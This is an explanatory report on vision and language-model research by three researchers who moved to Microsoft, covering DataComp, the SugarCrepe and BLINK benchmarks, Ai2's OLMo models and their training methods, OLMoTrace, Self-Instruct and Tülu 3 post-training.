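*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) set up a contest to build better training data, whereas most machine-learning contests supply a dataset and ask for a better model. It fixed the model (CLIP, which matches pictures with text), the training code and the amount of computing. All three of Microsoft's hires are among the 34 authors, with Krishna 21st, Hajishirzi 26th and Farhadi 27th. Ludwig Schmidt is listed last, in the senior position. Microsoft was one of several organisations whose gifts supported the research.

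Entrants in the main contest choose from a pool of 12.8 billion picture-caption pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The organisers had removed explicit material, blurred faces and discarded near-copies of test pictures, which would have rewarded memorisation. Every model trains on 12.8 billion pairs, counting repeats, so if an entrant keeps a quarter of the pool, the model trains on each pair four times. The finished model takes 38 tests without further training.

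Groups with less computing power can enter smaller versions of the contest. The smallest run takes four hours on one graphics processor, and the largest takes 81 hours on 512.

Gadre and colleagues tried six simple approaches themselves. The first three used the whole pool, picked pairs at random, and applied basic rules about language, caption length and picture size. Two others kept pairs whose captions named an ImageNet category, or pairs whose pictures resembled ImageNet's. The sixth used an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption fitted its picture, and kept the best pairs. The table gives ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, for pools of four sizes.

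| Filter | 12.8 million pairs | 128 million | 1.28 billion | 12.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 17.6 | 45.9 | 72.3 |
| Basic rules | 3.8 | 22.6 | 51.6 | not listed |
| Caption names an ImageNet category | 4.6 | 25.5 | 56.1 | not listed |
| Picture resembles ImageNet's | 4.3 | 26.8 | 57.2 | not listed |
| Best 30% by CLIP score | 5.1 | 27.3 | 57.8 | 76.4 |
| Resembles ImageNet's and high CLIP score | 3.9 | 29.7 | 63.1 | 79.2 |

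The best filter combined two of the approaches and discarded almost nine-tenths of the largest pool. OpenAI's original CLIP model, with the same design and the same computing, had reached 75.5 per cent, so better data alone added 3.7 points. Some of that gain is specific to ImageNet, because the filter favoured pictures like those in it. Averaged over all 38 tests, the score rose by 4.2 points, from 62.1 to 66.3, compared with 6.9 points on ImageNet. Both parts of the filter also used OpenAI's CLIP to judge the pairs, so the new dataset was not fully independent of that model.

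The results also indicate how far researchers can trust small experiments. Gadre and colleagues found that the ranking of filters was broadly stable across sizes, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. But the filter that won at the three larger sizes came fourth at the smallest. A team that tested only at the smallest size would have chosen the CLIP score alone, which scored nearly three points lower than the winning filter at full size.

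### Tests that a model can pass without looking

A high score means little if a model can get it by a shortcut. In one family of tests, a model must pick the right caption for a picture from two or more that use nearly the same words. One caption might read "a girl in white facing a man in black", for example, while the other swaps the two colours. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave only the captions from such tests to a grammar checker and to Vera, a model from Hajishirzi's group that estimates how plausible a statement is. On nine of ten tasks, these programs beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

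They succeeded because simple rules had produced the tests' incorrect captions, and many were nonsense, such as "the grass is eating the horse". Krishna is the senior author of both SugarCrepe and one of the flawed tests, CREPE, which was published only months earlier.

Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible wrong captions and checked by hand that each really was wrong. Then they balanced the set. For each pair of captions, they calculated the gap

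g = score(right caption) − score(wrong caption)

for both blind programs. A positive gap means that the program would guess correctly. For every group of examples with gaps near (*g*₁, *g*₂), they kept an equal number with gaps near (−*g*₁, −*g*₂), so each blind program is wrong about as often as it is right. On the final 7,512 examples, both programs scored about 50 per cent, the same as chance.

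Researchers had been improving CLIP by training it on wrong captions made by the same kinds of rules, but this popular method helped much less on SugarCrepe. When the wrong captions exchanged two words or phrases, the training raised accuracy from 69 to 94 per cent on old-style captions but only from 71 to 76 on SugarCrepe's, where people scored 99.5. The models had mostly learned to spot bad captions. However, the balancing removes only the two shortcuts that Hsieh and colleagues looked for, so a model might still find another, such as a quirk of ChatGPT's style.

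*BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), with Krishna and Wei-Chiu Ma as joint senior authors, applied a similar check to models that answer questions in words. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, wrote a detailed description of each picture, and a text-only version of GPT-4 answered the questions from that description alone. On MMBench, a popular test, the text-only model scored 5.7 points higher than GPT-4V did with the pictures. So MMBench mostly tested for information that a good caption already contains.

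BLINK consists of 3,807 multiple-choice questions that are hard to answer from a caption. Its 14 tasks include judging which of two marked points is nearer the camera, finding the same spot in two photographs, and telling which way the camera moved between two views. People can answer most of the questions almost at once. They averaged 95.7 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for GPT-4V and 38.1 per cent for random guessing. A model given captions instead of the images did no better than chance.

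Some specialised vision networks did far better. One that estimates depth chose the nearer point 97.6 per cent of the time, compared with 59.7 per cent for GPT-4V. A neural network could therefore extract the information from the pictures, but general-purpose models had not learned to. Fu and colleagues suggested distilling the specialised networks into the general-purpose models.

The gap has since narrowed a great deal. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, has a page called *Visual Perception on Blink 41 (val)* that lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 87.4 in January 2026, about eight points below people. It lists GPT-5 at 66.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 73.7. These figures are only approximate, as another page on the site, *General Multimodal Understanding on BLINK*, lists GPT-5 at 57.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.1 without explaining the difference. Small changes in presentation can affect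 scores. Fu and colleagues found that even the size and colour of the circles marking the points affected GPT-4V's accuracy. Companies have released stronger models since, so the gap may now be smaller.

As scores rose, researchers built harder versions. *BLINK-Twice* (2025) combines perception with reasoning and found that models that reason at length were still limited by their initial perception of the image. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) uses Hard-BLINK, in which models must pick the nearest of three, four or five points instead of two.

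### From datasets to a company's models

Krishna helped write the BLINK test, but a model he helped develop does not do well on it. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose last two authors are Farhadi and Krishna, describes vision-language models that Ai2 trained partly on PixMo, its collection of human-made image data. On Wizwand's January list, the eight-billion-parameter version scores 51.3 on BLINK, about the same as GPT-4V two years earlier and well below the 69.1 of Qwen3-VL-8B, a Chinese model of similar size. The four-billion-parameter version scores higher, at 57.5, so the format of the questions may explain part of the shortfall.

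The three researchers' record is a better guide to their working habits. DataComp changed the data while holding everything else fixed, and SugarCrepe and BLINK used models that could not see the images as controls. Researchers who work this way will probably choose a company's training data by controlled experiment and remove test material from it first. If Microsoft's reports describe such work, that would fit the researchers' record but would be weak evidence of their personal influence, because DataComp's code is public and other laboratories also run data experiments.

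This work can't be used to predict how good Microsoft's models would be, because that also depends on computing power and on the data the company can license or collect. What DataComp found about picture-caption pairs may not apply to the code and prose that language models learn from. ProcTHOR's results suggest that adding thousands more of the software environments in which Microsoft trains its coding agents may help little if they all differ from real programming work in the same way.

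## Training runs of fully open language models

Hajishirzi's largest project at Ai2 was the OLMo series of language models. DataComp's entrants chose only the data, but the OLMo team also had to choose the model and the training program, and all three had to work together in a single expensive run.

Besides the data and code, Ai2 published each run's logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training. Researchers can change one thing and resume training from a mid-run checkpoint to test what that change causes, which they can't do with the final weights alone. The published data also helps research on membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular document was in its training data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for this task, uses OLMo 2's published data, so researchers can check each guess against the actual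 training data.

Few groups could afford to repeat a whole training run, so most reruns cover only part of the original. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the full six trillion tokens of training data and a sample of about 157 billion tokens for cheaper experiments.

Hajishirzi is the last author of the main papers on OLMo 2, OLMoE and Olmo 3. Farhadi is also an author on all three, but Krishna is not on any of them. Walsh, Soldaini, Groeneveld and Lo, the first four names on the OLMo 2 paper, also moved to Microsoft.

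### The series

The first OLMo appeared in February 2024 with seven billion parameters. Ai2 trained it on Dolma, its public collection of about three trillion tokens from web pages, code, academic papers, books and encyclopedias. The model scored 28.3 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, where guessing gives 25. A revised version released that April scored 54.3 after training with about the same amount of computing. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) attributes the improvement to a better mixture of data, presented in a better order.

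| Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, February 2024 | 7 billion | about 2.4 trillion | first model trained on Dolma |
| OLMoE, September 2024 | 6.9 billion, 1.3 billion active | 5.1 trillion | mixture of experts |
| OLMo 2, November 2024 to March 2025 | 7, 13 and 32 billion | 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion | stable training, new mid-training data |
| Olmo 3, November 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | about 6 trillion each | new data, longer documents, reasoning |
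| Olmicro, November 2026 | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 0.6 to 5.3 trillion | small models that need less memory |

The first token count is an estimate based on the common rule that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token.

### Sending each token to eight experts

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, wanted a model that was cheap to run but knew more than a small model can hold. They made each transformer layer's feed-forward block a mixture of 64 small experts, with a router that picks eight for each token:

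output(x) = Σ pᵢ · Eᵢ(x), summed over the eight experts with the highest pᵢ

Here *x* is the list of numbers that represents the token, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the router gives to that expert. The probabilities of all 64 experts add up to 1. Suppose a smaller layer had four experts with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and used the top two. Its output would be 0.5 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's, and the other two experts would not run. Each layer with 64 experts has more than four billion possible groups of eight.

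A router can fall into the habit of sending most tokens to a few favourites, which leaves the other experts poorly trained. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore added two penalties to the usual loss:

L = L_CE + 0.01 · L_LB + 0.001 · L_RZ

*L*_CE is the ordinary next-token loss. *L*_LB grows when the experts receive unequal shares of the tokens, and *L*_RZ grows when the router's raw scores become very large, which can make training unstable.

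The finished model uses less than a fifth of its parameters on any one token. It scored 54.1 on MMLU. The best rival with about one billion active parameters scored 48.5, and a seven-billion-parameter OLMo that needed more than twice as much computing to train scored 54.9. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which uses all its parameters on every token, scored 66.9.

The controlled experiments may be more useful to other developers than the model. In the researchers' tests, mixture-of-experts models trained about twice as fast as ordinary models with the same number of active parameters. Many small experts worked better than a few large ones. Adding an expert that every token uses, as earlier work had recommended, did not help. Starting from an already trained ordinary model helped only when the computing budget was small.

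### How OLMo 2 avoided loss spikes

In the April 2024 model, the loss often jumped suddenly during training, and the jumps became more frequent as models grew. Walsh and colleagues found that jumps in the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the correction for every parameter, often came before jumps in the loss. The gradient's norm, the overall size of those corrections, also rose slowly throughout the run. Together, these problems would eventually have made a larger model impossible to train.

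To compare remedies, the team defined a spike score as the percentage of values that lie at least seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000. One cause of spikes was repetition in the data. Batches that set off spikes often contained long runs of the same few characters or words, so the team removed every document that repeated a sequence of up to 13 tokens at least 32 times. This prevented many of the spikes but did not affect the slow growth.

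The starting values of the parameters mattered more. Each layer passes a list of numbers to the next, and if every layer enlarges them slightly, they become huge by the end. Walsh and colleagues measured this with

λ = (1/n) · log(‖v′‖ / ‖v‖)

where *n* is the number of layers and ‖*v*‖ and ‖*v*′‖ are the sizes of the list at the first and last layers. Ideally λ is zero. In a model with 32 layers, a λ of 0.1 means that the numbers grow about 25-fold. Earlier OLMo models gave later layers smaller starting values. OLMo 2 draws every starting value from the same distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, which brought λ closer to zero. In a test run that the team had deliberately made unstable, the spike score of the gradient fell from 0.40 to 0.03.

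Two further changes worked only as a pair. A transformer layer rescales numbers to a standard size before it processes them, and OLMo 2 rescales the result afterwards instead:

- before: h = x + Attention(Norm(x))
- after: h = x + Norm(Attention(x))

Attention lets a token draw on earlier tokens by comparing a list of numbers called a query with other lists called keys. OLMo 2 also rescales the queries and keys so that no single comparison can produce an extremely large value. With both changes, the spike score fell from 0.108 to 0.069. The team had also been using weight decay, a common precaution that shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. It stopped applying weight decay to the embeddings that represent tokens, which had become too small. In a separate experiment, this change lowered the score from 0.16 to 0.092.

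These tests had different starting points, so their improvements can't be added together. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that most of the remedies came from other laboratories' papers. Ai2's contribution was to find a combination that worked and publish the measurements.

### Mid-training and microanneals

Pre-training used at least 90 per cent of OLMo 2's computing, and its data was mostly web pages. Mid-training then used Dolmino, a mixture of the best web pages, academic papers, questions with answers, and 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics, nearly all of it synthetic. During mid-training, the seven-billion-parameter model's average score on ten tests rose from 53.0 to 62.9, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 24.1 to 67.5.

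In this stage, the team switches to better data and steadily lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, to zero. Lowering the learning rate is called annealing. To separate the two effects, the team also annealed on a sample of the old data. The average on multiple-choice tests rose from 69.6 to 74.0, and the best new mixtures in that round reached 75.7, so most of that improvement came from annealing. In mathematics, the score slipped from 28.5 to 27.0 with the old data, while one of the new mixtures raised it to 52.0. The final GSM8K result also reflects practice for that test, because part of the synthetic data consisted of GSM8K's own training questions with different numbers.

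A learning rate of 0.0006 gave a lower loss than 0.0003 for more than 200 billion tokens, but then 0.0003 did better. A short experiment would therefore have favored the wrong rate, though the difference in loss almost disappeared after annealing.

A full mid-training run used at least 50 billion tokens, too many for testing every candidate source separately. The team's cheaper substitute was the microanneal:

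1. Choose one source, or a few related ones.
2. Mix it with about the same amount of ordinary web text.
3. Continue training a pre-trained model on this small mixture while lowering the learning rate to zero.
4. Compare the model's scores before and after.

The nineteen microanneals used 130 billion tokens in total, fewer than three full runs of 50 billion tokens each would have used. The table gives the results of some of the microanneals on 200 GSM8K questions that the team had set aside. The proportion of web text varied across the microanneals.

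| Mathematics data | Total tokens | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the microanneal) | none | 28.5 |
| First collection, 35% of the mixture | 576 million | 63.5 |
| First collection, about 12% of the mixture | 1.72 billion | 61.0 |
| First collection, two copies | 798 million | 66.0 |
| First collection, four copies | 1.57 billion | 65.0 |
| TinyGSM, with answers as computer code | 3.17 billion | 25.0 |
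| TinyGSM, rewritten in ordinary language | 6.40 billion | 65.5 |

The effect of rewriting TinyGSM, a set of synthetic word problems, is far too large to be due to chance. Walsh and colleagues also concluded that repeating the first collection helped, but the rise from 63.5 to 66.0 is too small to support that conclusion, because with only 200 questions, chance alone can move a score by six or seven points.

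Ai2 improved its microanneal method for Olmo 3 by adding a control run. Walsh and colleagues had compared each microanneal with the model before that training, so the measured gain included whatever any extra training would have added. Ettinger and colleagues usually trained on five billion tokens of the candidate source mixed with five billion of web text, and compared the result with a run on ten billion tokens of web text alone. They tested 25 mathematics sources in 80 microanneals and kept five of the sources.

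They also ran five rounds of full 100-billion-token tests, because sources that help when tested separately have to share a limited number of tokens in a mixture. A mixture weighted towards mathematics, code and reasoning scored higher than the final one on code (35.6 against 31.2) but lower on multiple-choice science questions (62.5 against 66.4).

For the final OLMo 2 models, the team repeated mid-training with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting weights, using the model-soup method that Farhadi had helped develop for image classifiers. In tests on six data mixtures, averaging three runs nearly always matched or beat the best single run, but for one mixture the mathematics score fell from 60.5 to 43.0.

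### Predicting a good data mixture

Microanneals show whether a data source is worth using, but not how to proportion dozens of sources in pre-training, where the main run is too expensive to repeat. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method Ai2 developed for choosing those proportions while building Olmo 3. Hajishirzi is fifth of the paper's eight authors, four of whom later moved to Microsoft.

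Olmix starts by training a "swarm" of tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on three billion tokens apiece. Every model gets a different mixture. Such small models would score near chance on many exams, so the researchers measure bits per byte, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the correct answer. For each test *i*, they fit a formula to the results:

f̂ᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ · p)

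The list *p* holds the proportion of each source, and *A*ᵢ holds one number per source. A source with a strongly negative number helps on that test. The constant *c*ᵢ is a floor that no mixture can get below. A computer then looks for the mixture with the lowest average prediction over all *n* tests:

minimise (1/n) Σ f̂ᵢ(p) + λ · KL(p ‖ p₀), subject to pⱼ ≤ k · Nⱼ / R for every source j

The second term penalises mixtures that are far from *p*₀, the proportions in which the data naturally occurs. Without it, the search found the mixtures with the best predicted results, but the models trained on them were worse because the search had exploited errors in the fitted formulas.

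The limit at the end prevents too much repetition. *N*ⱼ is the number of tokens available from source *j*, *R* is the length of the planned run, and *k* is the most times a source may be used. If a run of one trillion tokens has 50 billion tokens of code available and *k* = 4, code can make up at most 20 per cent of the mixture. A mixture with 40 per cent code would use the same code eight times, and a model learns less from each repeat. This effect doesn't show up in the tiny models, because they train on too little data to run out of code. Earlier methods had no such limit. When Chen and colleagues left it out of the final search, the result was a mixture that used one source five times.

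The method depends on tiny models ranking mixtures in the same order as larger ones. Chen and colleagues compared the tiny models' rankings with those of one-billion-parameter models and found a rank correlation of about 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. For models with one million parameters, the correlation was 0.73, too low to rely on. The number of tiny models needed grows in proportion to the number of sources, and Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3(*m* + 1) for *m* sources, or 195 for 64.

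A team's training data keeps changing as the team adds new collections and improves the filters on old ones. After each change, Olmix freezes the proportions among the unchanged sources and treats them as a single source. In an example from Chen and colleagues, three sources have the proportions 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. When a fourth is added, the results of a new, smaller swarm indicate that the old group should get 40 per cent and the new source 60. Multiplying the old proportions by 0.4 gives a new mixture of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6.

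This shortcut can fail when old and new sources affect the same tests. Adding code, for instance, probably changes the best share of web pages about software, so Chen and colleagues recommend recalculating that share too.

They tested the method on five successive changes that ended with 64 sources. Starting again after every change took 832 tiny models and improved bits per byte by 12.2 per cent over the natural proportions, while freezing took 216 and improved it by 11.6 per cent. The best mixture reached the natural mixture's final score in about a third of the training steps. By the six-operations rule, however, all 832 tiny models together need less than a thousandth of the computing for Olmo 3's larger model. The saving from freezing therefore matters more for a team's time, or for a laboratory with little hardware, than for the total computing needed for a large model.

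The largest models in these tests had one billion parameters, and the natural proportions are an easy standard to beat. A mixture optimised for one stage of training may also not help in another. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues reused in mid-training the web proportions they had optimised for pre-training, and found no improvement over the natural ones.

### Olmo 3 and its open-weight rivals

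Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025 and an update, Olmo 3.1, on 12 December, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3*. The design changed little from OLMo 2, apart from a form of attention that needs less compute, in which three out of four layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. The data changed much more. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents and removed spam, non-English text and duplicates, leaving 9.7 billion. They added over 100 million academic documents, which a program converted from PDF to plain text. These supplied long texts for a final stage that extended the model's working context from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000.

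They also discarded the worst web pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times, instead of keeping only the best quarter of the text and using each page once.

The table compares the larger base model (before post-training) with its predecessor and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Olmo team used the first five groups of tests to make decisions during development and set the last four tests aside until the end.

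| Test | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.9 | 61.9 | 64.7 |
| Code | 20.5 | 39.7 | 48.3 |
| Science, multiple choice | 75.3 | 74.5 | 82.2 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 84.2 | 85.6 | 89.3 |
| Questions with written answers | 79.1 | 79.8 | 68.5 |
| LBPP (code), kept aside | 8.2 | 21.8 | 40.3 |
| DeepMind Math, kept aside | 22.0 | 29.6 | 40.7 |
| MMLU Pro (knowledge), kept aside | 46.9 | 49.7 | 61.1 |
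| BBH (reasoning), kept aside | 64.6 | 77.6 | 81.1 |

Olmo 3 improved greatly in code and mathematics, which its new data emphasised, and hardly at all in general knowledge. It trailed Qwen by 3 points on the mathematics tests used to guide development and by 11 on the one not used. The corresponding gaps in code were 9 and 19 points. The team had probably tuned the data to its development tests to some extent, although Qwen's developers may also have trained on material close to the other tests. Olmo 3 led on tests that required written answers, partly because of the format. On SQuAD, a reading test, Qwen scored 97.9 when the questions were multiple choice and 64.9 when it had to write the answers.

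After further training in step-by-step reasoning, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B came close to Qwen 3 32B, which was trained on about six times as many tokens. Olmo scored higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest (78.1 to 70.9), and on a test of following precise instructions (68.1 to 37.3). It scored lower on a programming test (83.3 to 90.2) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (57.5 to 67.3).

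Ettinger and colleagues called the Olmo 3 base models the strongest fully open collection. But in their own comparison, K2-V2, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters from the LLM360 project, scored 72.9 in mathematics, 11 points above Olmo 3.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a tool that finds phrases in an OLMo model's answer that also occur word for word in the model's training data. Hajishirzi and Farhadi are among the senior authors. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

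Reading all of that for every answer would be impractical, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To look up a phrase, a program starts in the middle of the list, decides which half the phrase belongs in, and repeats with that half. About 40 steps are enough to search trillions of positions. The entries next to where the search stops share the longest opening with the phrase, so the tool can find the longest match from each starting point in the answer with one search.

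OLMoTrace then keeps the matches made up of the least common words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation. For 98 real conversations, the search took 4.46 seconds on average. In one example, OLMo correctly solved a contest problem that required the number of ways to choose four things from ten, and OLMoTrace found the same calculation, with the result 210, in the post-training data.

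A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model produced them because of that document, since it might have learned the phrase from many other documents or inferred it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as the cause of an answer, or even as evidence that it is true.

The absence of a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Every new name breaks the exact match, and for passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source first much less often than a rival method did. Matches may also lie outside the part of an answer that matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo 2 model's answers to moral questions and found 86 per cent of the matching tokens in its intermediate reasoning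 and about 1 per cent in the decision. But a decision takes only a few words, so it could not have contained many matches.

To establish whether training data caused a result, researchers have to change the data and train again. Ettinger and colleagues did this after finding test questions in Olmo 3's mid-training sources. They ran mid-training twice on 100 billion tokens, with and without the leaked material. Without it, scores fell on DROP, a reading test, but the team had also removed thousands of legitimate practice questions, which may have contributed to the fall. GSM8K, a math test, had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it without the leaked copies, perhaps because their format differed from the test's. A search for matching text would have suggested that the leak had raised the GSM8K score.

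### Fully open models in late 2026

Ai2 has continued the programme since the March departures, but its newest base models are small. On 30 November 2026 it began a week of fully open releases with Olmicro, a set of five models, the largest of which has less than a tenth of the parameters of Olmo 3 32B. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, researchers had asked for models they could study on modest hardware. Ai2 published 1,707 checkpoints, so researchers can see when a model of each size acquires a given skill.

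Four-fifths of Olmicro's layers replace attention with a recurrent method, which keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of a record of each one. The design builds on Olmo Hybrid, which Ai2 presented at the COLM conference in October. The largest Olmicro needs 1.55 gibibytes of memory for a context of 64,000 tokens, compared with 7.50 for a similar model that uses attention in every layer, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news summary.

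Olmicro 2.7B averaged 56.5 on Ai2's tests. SmolLM3, another small open model, averaged 56.7 after training on more than twice as many tokens. But oaoage reported that Olmicro did worse than rivals that emphasise mathematics and code, and that newer hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 did better on long documents. Ai2 also fitted a trend to the four smaller models and predicted the largest one's score to within 0.3 points. That is encouraging for methods that rely on small experiments, although the largest model is only about twice the size of the next largest.

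### How much Ai2 did with how little

Ai2's reputation for getting good results with little computing comes mainly from comparisons like the one below. Walsh and colleagues estimated the arithmetic in each training run by counting six operations per parameter for each training token, then compared it with the model's average score on ten tests.

| Base model | Operations (10²³) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
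| OLMo 2 7B | 1.8 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 61.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.2 | 67.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 67.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 4.6 | 68.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 13.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 21.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 35.0 | 74.9 |

The smallest OLMo 2 in the table beat Llama with a quarter of the computing, and the 13-billion-parameter version beat the smaller Qwen with little more than half of Qwen's computing. Google's Gemma 2 9B was about as efficient as OLMo 2. The computing figure for the larger Qwen is uncertain because Walsh and colleagues list it as 16 in one place and 35 in another. Only 35 fits the rule if the model trained on 18 trillion tokens, the most its developers have acknowledged.

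Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, or nearly 1.4 million processor-hours. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per processor-hour. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported $5.6 million for V3, a far larger model, so Ai2's cost was low but not exceptional for a model of its size. The first stage of pre-training took about 977,000 processor-hours. At the speed the team reported, an uninterrupted run would have needed about 780,000, so crashes, slowdowns and other delays took up roughly a fifth of the time.

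The $2.75 million covers training and testing the final model, including several attempts at post-training. It excludes salaries, most of the earlier experiments, and another 21 days on 224 processors for Olmo 3.1.

Ai2 also benefited from computing that other organisations had paid for. About 95 per cent of OLMo 2's pre-training tokens came from a public web collection that the DCLM project had already filtered. Larger or more capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3, generated much of Olmo 3's mid-training data by rewriting web pages or producing worked solutions. Ai2's figures do not include the cost of training those models.

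## Experiments on teaching models to follow instructions and reason

The largest OLMo runs mainly produced base models. Hajishirzi's groups have worked on the next step, post-training, since at least 2022. Post-training costs far less than pre-training, so her groups could run many more controlled comparisons. But most of the experiments started from another company's model or used one to write the training data, so any gain may come as much from that model as from the method.

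### Self-Instruct: a model that writes its own exercises

In 2022 OpenAI taught its models to follow instructions with examples and ratings from people, which were expensive and private. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write most of the examples itself. Hajishirzi is the last author. The process had five steps:

1. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example.
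2. A program showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six by people and two that GPT-3 had written earlier, and asked for new ones.
3. GPT-3 labelled each new instruction as a classification task, with only a few possible answers, or as something else.
4. GPT-3 wrote worked examples. For most tasks it wrote the input first. For classification it chose the answer first, because otherwise its inputs tended to share one answer. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences.
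5. The program discarded any instruction too similar to an existing one, along with those that mentioned pictures or graphs. It also removed faulty examples, such as outputs that merely repeated the input.

The similarity test in step 5 used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. An instruction stayed only if it scored below 0.7 against every other instruction in the pool.

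This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. When one of the researchers checked 200 examples, 92 per cent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 per cent of the outputs were correct. Every part was correct in 54 per cent of the examples checked.

Wang and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on this data and tested it on 119 other tasks, using ROUGE-L to compare its answers with reference answers. Its score rose from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-trained version, scored 40.8. A copy of GPT-3 trained on an earlier public collection, which had taken people a great deal of work to build, scored 37.9.

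Much of the gain probably came from GPT-3 learning what an answer looks like. Before this training, it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have. It scored well below the 25.7 reached by T5, a model with one-sixteenth as many parameters. Learning the form of an answer would also explain why the data helped even though nearly half the examples contained a mistake.

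Self-Instruct was self-distillation, since GPT-3 learned from its own outputs, but other researchers soon used the method with a stronger model as the teacher. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes how the makers of Alpaca used Self-Instruct to generate new questions and took the answers from text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model.

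### Tülu 3: three stages of post-training

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published a complete post-training recipe, with its data and code, in *Tülu 3*. They applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Hajishirzi is again the last author.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict the tokens of good example answers. The team used about 939,000 prompts, many of them synthetic. For variety, the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o write problems, each from the point of view of one of about 250,000 invented people, such as a machine learning researcher. GPT-4o also wrote the solutions to the mathematics problems, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs. The final run for the smallest model took only six hours on 32 processors.

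The second stage uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Stanford, trains on these pairs with the loss

L = −log σ( β log [π(c|x) / π_ref(c|x)] − β log [π(r|x) / π_ref(r|x)] )

Here *x* is the prompt, *c* the preferred answer and *r* the rejected one. π is the probability the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes.

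At the start the two copies agree, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the input to σ becomes log 4, its output is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. Older methods first train a separate reward model to predict people's preferences and then have the language model generate new answers for it to score, but DPO needs neither step.

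The team chose a variant that divides each logarithm by the number of tokens in the answer, to reduce the usual bias towards long answers. They made the pairs by having four models answer each prompt and GPT-4o rate the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The preferred answer was the one with the highest average rating, and the program picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. Adding new prompts improved the results, but forming more pairs from the same prompts (383,000 instead of 64,000) did not.

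The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name Lambert and colleagues introduced. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and the model earns a fixed reward only if the result is correct. The program might compare a number with the known answer or count the paragraphs in a reply that should have exactly three.

| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Meta's own version |
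|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 62.9 |
| 8 billion, GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 83.4 |
| 8 billion, MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
| 70 billion, average | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| 405 billion, average | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 79.0 |
| 405 billion, MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | 66.6 |

DPO raised the averages by two to four points, and RLVR raised them by about one point at most. RLVR helped mainly with the skills it trained. RLVR raised the largest model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 7.4 points after DPO had lowered that score. The smallest model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 85.5 over the last two stages.

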